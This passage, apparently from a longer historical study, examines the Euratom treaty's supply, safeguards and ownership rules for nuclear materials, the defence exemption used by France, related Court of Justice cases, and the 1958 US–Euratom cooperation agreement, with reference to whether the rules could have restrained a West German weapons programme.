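Bonn had insisted that users be able to buy elsewhere if the Agency failed them, and Article 66 allowed this. If the Commission found, at a user's request, that the Agency could not deliver within a reasonable time or could do so only at an excessive price, the user could buy directly from a supplier outside the Community for a year, and longer if the problem persisted. The user still had to show the Commission the proposed contract, so a West German utility could not use Article 66 to hide what it was buying. The Commission had a month to block the contract if it conflicted with the treaty's aims.

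For plutonium, the more important exception was Article 62. The Agency had first claim on special fissile materials, but the producer could keep them to meet its own needs, to store with the Agency's permission, or to pass to firms with which it had direct ties, for a programme it had reported to the Commission. A West German reactor operator whose research programme needed plutonium could thus keep what it produced.

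The supply rules also did not cover contracts under which a firm sent material away for processing and got it back. The firm only had to notify the Agency of the contract and the amounts. The Commission could also exempt small quantities for research.

The chapter's weakest point was the uncertain future of its supply rules. Bonn had wanted a review after four years. Article 76 instead provides that the Council "may" confirm the rules after seven years, and that if it does not, new ones are to be adopted by unanimous vote. The article does not specify what applies in the meantime.

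The seven years ended on 31 December 1964 without the Council confirming the rules. According to *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), a report in a German law journal, the Commission had proposed a revised chapter that November, but the Council adopted nothing. France concluded that the old rules had lapsed, stopped reporting investments, and bought and sold nuclear fuel without the Agency. The Commission tried to persuade France that no legal gap existed and did not sue until March 1971. The Court of Justice ruled in the Commission's favour that December, but by 1973 the Council had still not adopted a new chapter.

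West German ministers had opposed the Agency's monopoly on supply contracts in 1956, but France was the country that abandoned it, and nobody stopped France for almost seven years. This suggests that the monopoly was a weak restraint on a determined government. It is weaker evidence about West Germany, which had little domestic uranium and depended on foreign suppliers whether or not the Agency signed the contracts.

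### A test of declared use

The safeguards chapter had no seven-year clause. Article 77 required the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as stated by the users". Under this declared-use control, the user stated a purpose and the Commission checked whether the material was used for it.

The treaty required firms to use nuclear material for the purpose they had declared. A firm that put plutonium into a bomb would break this rule if it had declared the plutonium for reactor research, but not if it had declared it for a bomb. Article 84 adds that the Commission may not discriminate according to the purpose of the material, so inspectors could not be stricter with a user because its stated purpose was military. The same article exempts material from safeguards once its owner is processing it for defence.

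The Six knew of a formula that barred military use. In December 1957 France, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands joined other West European states in a convention on shared nuclear projects, such as a joint reprocessing company. The convention, quoted in *Die internationale Kontrolle*, barred these projects from serving any military purpose, including the use of special fissile materials in weapons of war. France could accept this restriction because it applied only to joint projects and to material and services that the new organisation supplied. A similar restriction in Euratom would have applied to France's whole nuclear industry.

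Article 77 also required the Commission to enforce any safeguards commitments that Euratom made to outside suppliers. This was another way that peaceful-use conditions came to apply to imported material, above all American fuel. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards*, Euratom's safeguards developed largely because of American policy requirements.

The treaty required anyone who set up or ran a plant that produced, separated or used nuclear material to declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Operators of reprocessing plants also needed the Commission's approval for their chemical processes, as far as safeguards required it. All operators had to keep records that allowed the Commission to account for the material. The Commission could order them to deposit surplus special fissile materials with the Agency or in a store that it could inspect, but the owner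 could have the material back on request and "without delay".

The Commission recruited its own inspectors. It had to consult a member state before an inspector's first visit there, but not before later ones. Inspectors then had access "at all times" to all places, data and people dealing with safeguarded material, as far as their task required. The state could send officials with them, provided this did not delay the inspectors. If anyone opposed an inspection, the Commission had to apply for an order from the President of the Court of Justice, who had three days to decide. In urgent cases the Commission could issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities then had to ensure that the inspectors were given access.

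Euratom's inspections filled a gap that the Paris Agreements had left in the controls on West Germany, since one of the inspectors' main tasks was counting the plutonium in civil plants.

### Penalties for firms

Article 83 lists four penalties, in order of severity. The Commission could warn a firm, withdraw special advantages such as financial or technical help, place the firm under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal to the Court suspended the penalty unless the Court ordered immediate enforcement.

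All four penalties applied to persons and firms. If a government broke the rules, the Commission could direct it to end the infringement by a set date and had to inform the Council. If the state did not comply, the Commission or any interested member state could go straight to the Court. France or the Netherlands could therefore have sued West Germany without waiting for the Commission to sue, but the safeguards chapter contained no penalty for a government that lost.

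The penalties also depended on member states, which had to enforce them and appoint the outside administrator jointly with the Commission. This works well against a dishonest firm whose government is honest. If Bonn itself had ordered the diversion, it would have been responsible for taking plutonium away from people who were following its instructions.

### What it meant to own the plutonium

Under Article 86, Euratom owns all special fissile materials that a member state, person or firm in the Community produces or imports, provided they are subject to safeguards. National law decides who owns everything else, including natural uranium. Article 87 gives those who lawfully hold special fissile materials the widest right to use and consume them, subject to safeguards, health rules and the Agency's right of option. A utility could therefore use Euratom's plutonium in its reactor without paying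 Euratom rent.

The Agency kept a Financial Account to record the value of this property. If a firm recovered plutonium worth one million marks, the account would credit the firm with a million for material that had become Euratom's and debit it a million for the same material left in its hands. The entries would cancel out, so no money would change hands. If the price of plutonium then fell by a tenth, the firm would bear the 100,000-mark loss, since Article 89 assigns gains and losses in value to the holder.

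Euratom thus had the title, while the holders had the use and the financial risk. German lawyers struggled to fit this into their civil code, in which an owner normally has all three. *Die internationale Kontrolle* reports that one writer called the arrangement formal book ownership and another called it a functional division of ownership. Some argued that the holders were the real owners, others that Euratom was the owner and the holders merely had possession. The report itself concludes that Euratom's ownership had legal but no economic content, and that it is not far-fetched to call it a mere right of control.

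Euratom's title to the material still had some practical effect. It gave the Agency a reason to keep financial accounts of the material as well as records by weight, and it made the most severe penalty, confiscation, easier to justify. A government that confiscates a firm's property is normally held responsible for the loss, but Euratom would only be taking back material it already owned. The report also argues that the safeguards system makes sense only together with supply and ownership. But inspectors had the same access to natural uranium, which Euratom did not own, as to plutonium, which it did, so ownership added little to Euratom's ability to find a diversion. The plutonium also remained within West Germany's reach, because it stayed in German plants.

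### One batch of uranium

Suppose that, under the rules the Commission issued in 1959, a West German research centre buys 10 tonnes of natural uranium for a reactor with a heat output of 40 megawatts. It wants to have the used fuel reprocessed in a West German plant and keep the plutonium for research.

The centre sends the Supply Agency an order that states the proposed use. The Agency can refuse only on the narrow grounds of Articles 52 and 61, and the centre can take a refusal to the Commission. If the uranium comes from outside the Community, the importer must notify the Commission on the day it arrives. The centre owns the uranium under West German law.

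By then the Commission should already have known about the reactor. Firms in the nuclear industry had to report large investment projects to it three months before they signed the first contracts. The Commission could discuss a project and send its views to Bonn, but it could not forbid it. Under the Euratom Commission's *Regulation No 2* (1959), the centre also had to declare the reactor's design at least 15 days before it started up or received its first safeguarded material. The declaration had to give the reactor's power, its yearly hours of operation, the weight and composition of the first fuel charge, the planned burn-up (the heat drawn from each kilogram of fuel) and the amount of recoverable isotopes in the used fuel. The centre also had to notify the West German authorities of these communications, so Bonn could know what the Commission had been told.

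In 250 days at full power, the reactor makes roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium, more than the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for one bomb. The fuel is irradiated only briefly, so the plutonium is well suited to a weapon.

Under the Euratom Commission's *Regulation No 8* (1959), fuel stays on the books at its initial composition until it leaves the site, so the plutonium is missing from the accounts and the Commission's ledger shows 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The rule is reasonable, since nobody can weigh plutonium inside a fuel rod. The centre must send a monthly return and an inventory by the fifteenth of the following month, but in months when no fuel moves it sends only a form marked "position unchanged". The inventory must give the number of fuel elements, which inspectors can count on a visit.

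The accounts change when the fuel goes to the reprocessing plant. The centre notifies the Agency of the processing contract and states how much uranium the reactor consumed and how much plutonium it produced, allowing for "the unavoidable margin of error". Because the centre and the plant are both in the Community and the material will return to the centre, the Commission cannot oppose the contract. If the centre had chosen a plant outside the Community, the Commission could have objected only on the ground that the work would be inefficient, unsafe or wasteful.

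The Commission has more say over the reprocessing plant. The chemical process needs its approval, and it could probably reject one that left inspectors unable to measure the plutonium. It could not reject reprocessing itself, because it can judge the process only on what the safeguards require. The plant then files its own monthly returns, which list the plutonium in grams and the weight of each isotope, so the Commission can see that this batch would make good weapon material. It has no ground for objecting, because the centre declared the plutonium for research and still holds it for that purpose.

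The separated plutonium belongs to Euratom, and the centre must offer it to the Agency. The centre may keep what its own programme requires. The Commission can order it to deposit the rest, but must return that plutonium when the centre asks. Commission inspectors may visit at any stage, accompanied by West German officials if Bonn wishes. At the end of this process, the centre lawfully holds enough plutonium for a bomb.

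### Where a diversion would show

If someone removed fuel elements from the reactor store, the next count would show that some were missing. The thief could substitute dummies, but the reprocessing plant would find almost no plutonium when it dissolved them.

The centre might instead understate how much plutonium the reactor had made. If it declared 8 kilograms and kept back the fuel containing the other 2, an inspector could estimate the total by multiplying the reactor's heat output by its days of operation, and find that about a fifth was missing. To hide this, the centre would also have to falsify its operating log and, if the fuel went to the reprocessing plant, agree on the false figures with the plant.

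A theft of plutonium is easiest to hide at the reprocessing plant, because the fuel arrives as solid rods that inspectors can count and becomes a liquid that operators can only sample and measure. Every measurement has an error, so small shortfalls are normal. An error of one per cent on a batch containing 10 kilograms of plutonium is 100 grams, and a thief who took that much each time would need 80 batches to collect 8 kilograms. In a plant that separated a tonne of plutonium a year, the same error would amount to 10 kilograms. Euratom's accounts were therefore a better safeguard for the small nuclear industry of the early 1960s than for a large one. *Regulation No 8* required operators to report abnormal losses at once, by the fastest means available, but this did not cover thefts small enough to pass as normal losses.

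Theft of stored plutonium is easy to detect because the inventory records how much there is and where it is kept, and an inspector can weigh it. How soon a theft is detected depends on when an inspector arrives.

If an inspector found 8 kilograms of plutonium missing, he would report it to the Commission, which could get an order for further inspections within days, direct Bonn to end the infringement, and inform the Council and thus the five other member governments. It could also punish the firm, although an appeal might delay the penalty. None of this would recover plutonium that a government wanted to keep, and the metal core of a bomb could be finished before the Court ruled. The Commission would mainly serve to warn West Germany's allies, who could put much more pressure on Bonn than Euratom could.

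West Germany could also have pursued weapons openly, because nothing in the safeguards chapter prevents a user from declaring a new purpose. If its government had renounced the 1954 undertaking and announced a weapons programme, it would not have been diverting material from its declared use. It would have broken its promise to its allies, and probably the conditions attached to any imported fuel, but Euratom would have had no grounds to object under Article 77 alone.

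### From the first regulations to the present ones

The first regulation, on design declarations, dates from 18 February 1959 and is numbered 2 in its English heading but 7 in its annex. Regulation No 8 took effect on 1 June 1959, but Euratom did not set up its inspectorate until May 1960, so for most of a year the Commission had accounts but no inspectorate to check them. By the end of 1960 inspections had begun in every member state that had nuclear installations.

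Howlett (1990), in *The Implementation of EURATOM Safeguards During the Research and Early Industrial Period*, calls these early operating years the system's "fledgling" phase. According to *Die internationale Kontrolle*, the press and legal scholars had paid hardly any attention to Euratom's controls before the debate over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even in 1973 little was known about their extent. It is therefore hard to judge how closely the inspectors watched West German plants in the 1960s, since their strong formal powers are only indirect evidence of what they did.

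The 1959 rules on accounts lasted until January 1977, when a new regulation from the European Commission (1976) combined the safeguards rules in a single text. Regulation 302/2005 later replaced it. According to EU Monitor's summary, *Regulation 2005/302*, the aim was still to keep nuclear materials from being used for purposes other than those "for which they were originally declared".

A 2025 regulation has now replaced Regulation 302/2005. The European Commission (2025) announced that the new regulation would enter into force on 6 July 2025. But according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, several annexes of the old regulation remain in use until 16 October 2028, when their replacements take effect.

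The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) resembles the 1959 rules in many ways. Operators must still submit monthly reports within 15 days of the end of the month, and they still need not include plutonium until the fuel leaves the reactor's accounting area. But the Commission now learns about plants much earlier. Operators must send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options of a large installation, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first material arrives, compared with 15 days under the 1959 rules.

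Operators must also measure all the nuclear material they hold at least once every 14 months and report any difference from their records, known as material unaccounted for. The regulation uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights materials by how useful they are for weapons. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and natural uranium at one ten-thousandth. The 10 tonnes of uranium in the example would count as one effective kilogram before entering the reactor, and the plutonium that came out would count as ten. An operator who ships more than one effective kilogram between France and another member state must tell the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. Under the 1959 rules, transfers within the Community appeared only in the monthly returns.

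In 2016 Euratom's more than 130 inspectors carried out 1,167 on-site inspections, almost a tenth of them unannounced. The largest share of the work is in France. Bonino and Oddou (2019), in *Safeguards in France*, count 326 Euratom inspections there in 2017, which took about 1,399 person-days, roughly 37 per cent of the inspection effort in the European Union. They call France the most heavily controlled nuclear weapon state in the world. Their figures cover only its civil plants, because the inspectors have no right to follow material into French weapons production.

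## The exemption for defence materials

The third paragraph of Article 84 keeps Euratom's inspectors out of French weapons production. In the 1957 English text of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, safeguards may not extend to "materials intended for the purposes of defence" while they are being specially prepared for those purposes, or afterwards, once the armed forces hold them in a military establishment under an operational plan. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) has "specially processed" instead of "specially prepared", but the conditions are the same.

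### Where inspection stops

Inspectors may check material that is intended for defence. If the CEA keeps 20 kilograms of separated plutonium in a civil vault and has declared it for bombs, they may weigh it like any other plutonium, because nobody has started processing it for weapons and the vault is not a military establishment. They also may not be more lenient with it, because the first paragraph of Article 84 forbids treating material differently according to its intended use. They lose access when a workshop starts turning it into part of a weapon.

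The treaty does not define when special preparation starts. Casting plutonium metal into a bomb core certainly counts. On a broad reading, preparation starts at the reactor, when an operator removes fuel early to obtain plutonium for weapons. That reading would exempt a military programme from reactor to warhead. On a narrow reading, inspectors would count all military plutonium until it reached the weapons workshop, and Euratom would know roughly how many bombs France could make. The safeguards chapter has no procedure for a government to certify that preparation has begun, and it gives no official the job of checking. If the Commission disagreed with a government, the Commission would have to go to the Court.

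The paragraph's literal wording also leaves a gap. A core that a workshop has finished but not yet delivered to the armed forces meets neither condition, so inspectors could in theory weigh it at the factory, which France is very unlikely to have intended.

The exemption covers particular material, not a whole country or industry. If a government dismantled a warhead and sent the plutonium to a power station, it would no longer be defence material, and safeguards would apply again. France can therefore have an uninspected weapons programme and still receive more Euratom inspections than any other member.

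Euratom's ownership ends at the same point, because Article 86 limits it to materials under safeguards. When the CEA's workshop begins work on the 20 kilograms, Euratom loses its title and French law decides who owns the plutonium. Euratom then has no claim on plutonium in a bomb and receives no compensation for it. If the CEA produced the plutonium itself, the entries in the Agency's Financial Account already cancel out, so the CEA owes nothing.

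Article 84 names no country, so Belgium, Italy and West Germany could invoke it on the same terms as France. West Germany's undertaking in the 1954 Paris Agreements not to make atomic weapons on its territory kept it from using the exemption for them. Euratom neither repeated nor enforced that undertaking. The exemption also covers other defence uses, such as fuel for submarine reactors, but the Paris Agreements also limited West Germany's warships.

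Euratom's later detailed rules, in Regulation 302/2005, allowed only nuclear-weapon states to exclude plants and material from the regulation's scope for defence purposes. There was no such restriction in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The German complaint

West German officials objected to the exemption during the negotiations. According to *Euratom and France's military plans*, a summary by the CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, Bonn considered the French demands contrary to the principle that the treaty should not discriminate between member states. It feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to avoid the inspections and data exchanges that its partners had to accept, while those partners indirectly helped French military research.

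The last fear had some basis. According to CVCE, the CEA's managers and most French politicians thought the Six might pay for part of France's civil nuclear programme, which would free French money for the military one.

In reply, French leaders repeated what Pinay had told Spaak in 1955, that parliament would reject any treaty that ended the weapons programme. They did not address the question of fairness, and would commit to purely civil use only if the whole world disarmed. The Suez crisis then convinced them that France needed the bomb as soon as possible. In January 1957 Adenauer gave way for the sake of the common market.

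The complaint correctly described what would happen, since only France had a weapons programme for the exemption to protect. It is weaker as a criticism of the text, because the inequality came from the Paris Agreements and Euratom left it as it was. A ban on all military use would have removed the inequality by putting France in West Germany's position, which the French government had ruled out. A clause reserving the exemption for France would have made West Germany renounce weapons a second time, in a treaty of unlimited duration. The wording the Six chose at least spared Adenauer a second renunciation when he was telling his cabinet that West Germany could revoke the first at any time.

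### If Bonn had revoked its promise

Suppose that in 1962 the West German research centre from the earlier example holds its 10 kilograms of plutonium, which it made from uranium mined in France. Bonn tells its WEU partners that circumstances have changed and that it no longer considers itself bound by the 1954 undertaking. The centre then declares defence as the plutonium's new use and prepares to send 8 kilograms to a weapons workshop run by the defence ministry.

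Under the safeguards chapter, the Commission checks only that material is used as declared, so the chapter would not stop the transfer. Once the workshop began its work, inspectors would lose access to the plutonium and Euratom would no longer own it. The centre would have broken no rule, so the Commission could not punish it. The Commission would also not have to report to the Council, because Article 82 requires a report only for infringements.

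The supply chapter contains no exemption for defence, so it might cause some delay. If the ministry's workshop did not count as a firm with direct ties to the centre, the centre would first have to offer the plutonium to the Supply Agency. The ministry could then order it from the Agency, but might get only part of its order if other users also wanted plutonium.

However, the Agency may refuse an order if the use is unlawful. The other five governments could have argued that Bonn's revocation of its 1954 undertaking was invalid, so making atomic weapons on West German territory was still unlawful. The Agency, the Commission and in the end the Court would then have had to judge a dispute about the Paris Agreements. This would have been the most serious obstacle in the Euratom treaty, but only if the 1954 undertaking was still in force.

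An opponent might also have argued that a West German bomb would wreck the Community and so breach Article 192, which the Court has described as a general obligation of cooperation. That argument would have been hard to win while France, another member, was building bombs. No Euratom rule would therefore have prevented West Germany from making a weapon with plutonium that carried no foreign conditions.

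The result is different if the centre made its plutonium from American fuel. The conditions that the United States attached to its deliveries would still apply even if Bonn withdrew its promise to its WEU partners. The Agency can refuse a use that breaks those conditions, and the Commission has to enforce Euratom's own safeguards commitments to outside suppliers. Sending this plutonium to a weapons workshop could therefore be an infringement even if the centre had declared it. The Commission could order Bonn to stop and could inform the Council. It could also withdraw the material from the centre, but it would need West German officials to do so.

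Even here the exemption causes a difficulty, because Article 84 applies it to imported material too. Once the workshop had started, Bonn could have claimed that inspectors had no right to enter. But the inspectors would already have known from the accounts that the plutonium had left the centre, and the United States could have stopped supplying fuel. The conditions on American fuel, unlike the treaty's own rules on declared use, would thus have restrained Bonn after a revocation. Article 52 recognises such conditions only from suppliers outside the Community, so a French or Belgian mining company could not have imposed them through the Agency.

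Bonn could also have sent the plutonium to a workshop in France without breaking its undertaking, which covered only West German territory. Article 84 does not require the military establishment to be in the country that produced the material. Article 103 obliges governments to show the Commission their draft nuclear agreements with countries outside the Community, so it would not have covered an agreement with France, a member. This route depended more on French consent than on a release from the undertaking.

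### Marcoule

France already had a plutonium centre when the Six signed the treaty. The CEA started its first production reactor, G1, at Marcoule on the Rhône in January 1956. G1 ran on natural uranium and produced about 40 megawatts of heat, as much as the reactor in the West German example. Two larger reactors, G2 and G3, followed in 1958 and 1959. The UP1 reprocessing plant began extracting plutonium from the fuel in 1958, and the first French bomb used plutonium from Marcoule.

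G2 and G3 also supplied electricity to the public grid, and UP1 later reprocessed fuel from civil power stations. Such a site is hard to divide into civil and military parts under Article 84, because the same fuel rod could help generate civil electricity while it made plutonium for a warhead. If a plant processes both civil and military fuel, inspectors have to check that the operator records all the plutonium from the civil fuel in the civil account. If that fuel yielded 100 kilograms and the operator recorded 98, the other 2 could go to the military side, where inspectors could not look for them. Inspectors would have to estimate the yield from the power stations' records and might attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

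The exemption left a weakness in the rules, but this is not evidence that France exploited it. France had little reason to divert civil plutonium, since it had its own uranium and could lawfully make plutonium for weapons. It valued the exemption mainly because it let France build its arsenal without foreign inspectors measuring it.

### France and the Supply Agency

The defence exemption did not release France from the supply chapter, but the French government treated the chapter as lapsed after 1964, even for civil trade. In November 1965 the government told French public and private firms that the rules no longer applied, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971), by the Court's adviser in the case that followed. The Supply Agency learned of this notice from a French firm's letter of September 1970.

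The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) lists the deals that the CEA had made without telling the Agency:

- It imported 3,555 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 1.15 per cent, from the Kahl centre in West Germany.
- It imported plutonium from Canada, and 116 kilograms more from ENEL, the Italian state electricity company.
- It supplied Italy's nuclear research committee with about 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.7 per cent.
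- It arranged for the processing of uranium from South Africa.

The uranium was far too weakly enriched for a bomb. The Italian plutonium was enough for fourteen bombs by the IAEA's measure, but the judgment does not record what the CEA did with it. The Commission complained that France had bypassed the Agency but did not allege that anyone had used the material for weapons.

Roemer notes that the Commission discovered these contracts through its own inspection reports, mostly in 1968. The discovery was fairly quick, since the CEA had apparently concluded the contracts that same year. Inspectors checking declared use in French civil plants noticed material that the Agency did not know about. The safeguards chapter therefore still worked in those plants while France ignored the supply chapter.

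When the Commission wrote to the CEA in April 1969, the CEA answered that it was following the government's position. France told the European Court of Justice that the Agency's role had in any case become a formality. Since 1960 buyers of natural uranium had negotiated their own contracts, which the Agency treated as concluded unless it objected within eight days. According to France, it had never objected. France also said that it had decided to build an enrichment plant to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly, while its partners preferred cheap imports. The Commission replied that the plant served France's military programme, and that joint buying still gave the Six a stronger position with the Americans.

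The Court rejected the claim that the rules had lapsed. The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and given it real powers, through "a limitation of authority or a transfer of powers". Those powers could return to the states only under an express provision of the treaty, and Article 76 was not one. Until the Council adopted new rules, the old ones remained provisionally in force. Uncertainty did not excuse France, which could have sued the Council for failing to act. It did not matter whether other members had suffered harm.

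France won one point. The Commission had complained that it no longer received annual reports on uranium mining, but the CEA had been publishing much of that information and the Commission had never asked for more. The Court found that France had broken its obligations on the undeclared contracts and ordered it to pay the costs, but imposed no other penalty.

The judgment also meant that a government could not escape Euratom's rules by deciding for itself that circumstances had ended them. Bonn held that argument in reserve for its 1954 undertaking, but could not have used it to expel the inspectors from its civil plants. But the ruling protects only powers that the states had given to the Community, and these did not include a power to forbid weapons.

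### Military uses outside the treaty

In 2005 the Court went further and held that the whole treaty does not apply to military activity. Britain had joined Euratom in 1973. From 1962 to 1996 its defence ministry ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The navy used the reactor to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion. When Britain dismantled it, the Commission asked for data on the disposal of the radioactive waste. The Commission made the request under Article 37, which lets it assess whether such waste could contaminate another member state. Britain refused, and the Commission sued.

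In Case C-61/03, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was a single aim, which had to include military sources. Britain answered that the Euratom treaty covered only civil uses. The Court agreed with Britain, mainly because the Euratom treaty, unlike the treaty founding the European Economic Community, has no general provision allowing members to depart from its rules to protect their defence interests. The same six states had signed both treaties on the same day. The judges inferred that the Euratom treaty was never meant to cover military activity, and they also pointed to the references to peace in its preamble. "The treaty is not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes," they wrote, in a passage quoted by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

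Leendert Geelhoed, the Court's adviser in this case, had recommended the opposite. Nuclear Engineering International reported his view that governments had to hand over such data unless doing so would compromise essential national security interests. Article 84 gives his view some support, because a treaty that never applied to military activity would not have needed to exempt defence materials from safeguards. The Court's defenders can reply that the exemption covers only safeguards, and that France would surely have demanded a similar one for the health and waste rules if those had applied to military plants.

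The nuclear-powered submarine *Tireless* arrived damaged in Gibraltar in May 2000, causing a political crisis between Britain and Spain. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, writes that it also caused deep public alarm around the bay. The Commission then brought another case, and the Court ruled for Britain again in March 2006.

If the 2005 reading had applied to West Germany in 1962, it would have removed even the weak obstacles in the supply chapter. The Agency could not have delayed an openly declared weapons programme by insisting on its right to the first offer, and the general duty of cooperation would not have applied to the programme. But the Court did not settle the question until 48 years after the Six signed the treaty, and it ruled against the advice of its advocate general. In 1962, neither West German lawyers nor the governments that wanted to stop a West German weapons programme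 could have counted on that outcome.

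## Who inspected West German material

Euratom's inspectors checked whether West German firms used their nuclear material as declared. The United States set a stricter condition for the fuel it sold, which had to stay out of weapons whatever the buyer declared. From 1977 the IAEA applied a similar test to all civil nuclear material in West Germany. Euratom's inspectors still kept a leading role because the United States had accepted them in place of its own in 1958, and because West Germany later made continued Euratom inspections a condition of joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

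### American uranium

For years after the war the United States kept its nuclear materials and know-how to itself. In December 1953 Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. He also proposed the body that became the IAEA in 1957.

The United States could withhold a great deal of uranium from anyone who refused its conditions. According to Skogmar, it and Britain together controlled most of the world's uranium outside the Eastern bloc. The American lead in enriched uranium was even larger. France had only started a small pilot enrichment plant in December 1957, according to a mid-1958 progress report by American officials for the National Security Council, printed as *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. West Germany had no enrichment plant.

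West German utilities could have avoided American fuel by building reactors that ran on natural uranium. The progress report conceded that foreign buyers might not want to depend on a fuel that only the United States sold. But it claimed that enriched fuel made reactors more compact and their electricity cheaper, and that American prices and supply terms were winning buyers over. A utility that chose an American design accepted American conditions for as long as it needed the fuel.

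The historian John Krige argues in *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* (2008) that the State Department deliberately used American dominance to divert French and West German resources into a civil programme under Euratom. If so, the policy failed in France, but it had better prospects in West Germany, which lacked uranium and plutonium reactors of its own.

### The terms of the 1958 agreement

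On 8 November 1958 the United States and Euratom signed an agreement to build American-type nuclear power stations in Euratom's six member states by the end of 1963, with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts. They estimated the cost at 350 million dollars, of which the American government would lend up to 135 million. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958) also provided for the sale of up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. That is enough for 1,200 bombs by the IAEA's measure, but fuel for power stations could be enriched to no more than 20 per cent, so it would have had to be enriched much further for use in bombs. Research reactors could use fuel enriched to 90 per cent, but each could hold no more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of the IAEA's figure for a bomb.

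In Article XI, Euratom promised that nobody in the Community would use American material or equipment for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for "any other military purpose". The promise also covered whatever the buyers produced with that material or equipment. It therefore applied to plutonium that a West German utility made by burning American uranium, or by burning French uranium in an American reactor.

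Article XI went further than the treaty's control, which checked that material was used as declared. A French laboratory that openly used American uranium for bomb research would have satisfied the treaty but broken Article XI. An annex also required the Euratom Commission to examine the design of any plant using American material and to approve it only if it would not serve a military purpose.

The Commission therefore had to know both how much plutonium a West German plant contained and whose uranium or reactor the plutonium came from.

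Under the agreement, the IAEA had the first option to buy any plutonium the Community did not need for peaceful uses, at the American price for plutonium as fuel. If the IAEA declined, the United States would buy it, but only during a reactor's first ten years and in most cases not after 1973. This gave utilities a reason not to stockpile plutonium. But the Community decided how much it needed, so a large research programme could absorb the surplus. The Americans also promised technical advice on designing reprocessing plants, which would help the six member states separate their own plutonium.

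The agreement gave the United States no inspectors in Europe, so American officials had no right to check the fuel in West German reactors themselves. The United States could help set up Euratom's inspection system, consult and exchange visits, and end the joint programme if the system did not work. An exchange of letters also allowed either side to verify the other's controls by scientific methods that both had approved.

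At first the agreement governed little West German material. By June 1960 the first call for proposals had produced one firm project, in Italy. The State Department blamed the energy market, since the oil shortage after Suez had passed and utilities no longer needed nuclear power urgently. A group of utilities around Stuttgart had signed a first design contract with an American company. Member states' earlier agreements with Washington also remained in force.

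### Why Washington gave up its inspectors

American agreements with other countries normally gave the United States access to operating records and to any places and data it needed to check compliance. Dulles explained why Euratom was an exception in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman*, sent to Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission on 23 May 1958. He wrote that two months of talks had shown that Euratom would break off negotiations if the Americans insisted on inspecting. The new Community needed "a status of equality" and could not accept outside inspection until the major powers accepted it too.

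Dulles thought IAEA inspection was also politically impossible. The Europeans argued that the IAEA's teams would include Soviet and East European staff, who would gain access to a crucial part of the economies of America's main continental allies. Dulles added that trusting Euratom with inspection would encourage it to build a good system.

In his letter, Dulles presented self-inspection, as critics came to call it, as a concession needed to reach a deal. But according to the State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (1960), the department had advocated from the beginning that Euratom's system should replace American inspection. Dulles may well have been right that the Europeans would otherwise have walked out, but his department had not tried very hard to find out. The United States had the fuel, the reactors and the loan, but it wanted European integration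 more than the Europeans wanted American reactors, which weakened its bargaining position.

The briefing paper gives another reason, which officials could hardly have used in public. It admits that American inspection rights had "very little validity in fact" because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them properly. The 1958 progress report counted only six American-built reactors in use abroad, but it already called recruiting enough inspectors for a worldwide system a formidable problem. So Washington gave up a right it hardly used in exchange for a permanent inspectorate on the spot. This was probably a good bargain in West Germany, where a few visiting Americans could not have kept track of a growing industry, but it set a poor example for other buyers.

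### The protest from Vienna

In May 1958 Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, wrote to both Strauss and Eisenhower to demand that the IAEA safeguard the material. Cole was a former US congressman who had chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He argued that inspecting other countries' material was the core of the IAEA's work, and that if one region could inspect itself, others would want to do the same, perhaps beginning with a "Latinatom".

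In June the American press reported that members of the Atomic Energy Commission also had objections. Bernard Baruch, who in 1946 had presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, wrote to Eisenhower seeking reassurance that Euratom would not inspect itself.

The administration's progress report, which Lay forwarded, also warned that countries with stricter agreements might criticise the special arrangement. It justified the difference by the ties of the Six to NATO and by traditional American support for European unity. Neither reason concerned how well Euratom would count plutonium. France, one of the Six, was openly building a bomb.

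Cole's protest won some concessions. His discussions with Washington produced the IAEA's option on surplus plutonium and Euratom's promise to consult the IAEA and make its own system "reasonably compatible" with the IAEA's. Euratom also agreed that if the IAEA set up an international system, the parties would consult about handing safeguards over to it. None of these commitments required Euratom to admit an IAEA inspector. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Myron Kratzer, a former American safeguards official, calls the language that the negotiators added to ease the conflict hortatory, meaning it urged cooperation without requiring it.

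Congress was less troubled than Cole. It approved the international agreement on 20 August 1958, and Eisenhower signed the Euratom Cooperation Act eight days later. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959) records that officials then changed the detailed text to reflect the act and questions the committee had raised. The State Department claimed in its 1960 briefing that none of those questions had concerned safeguards, but it had prepared testimony on the subject for July 1958, so it must at least have expected some. The Atomic Energy Act was not an obstacle, because it required a guarantee of peaceful use from the foreign partner but not a right of entry for Americans.

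Robert McKinney, a former American representative in Vienna whom the committee had commissioned to study the programme, did take up the complaint. He thought American support for Euratom had undermined the IAEA. The Americans still supported the IAEA in other ways, and paid half of its operating budget according to a State Department report from about 1959, but they exempted the most important potential clients of the inspectorate they were financing.

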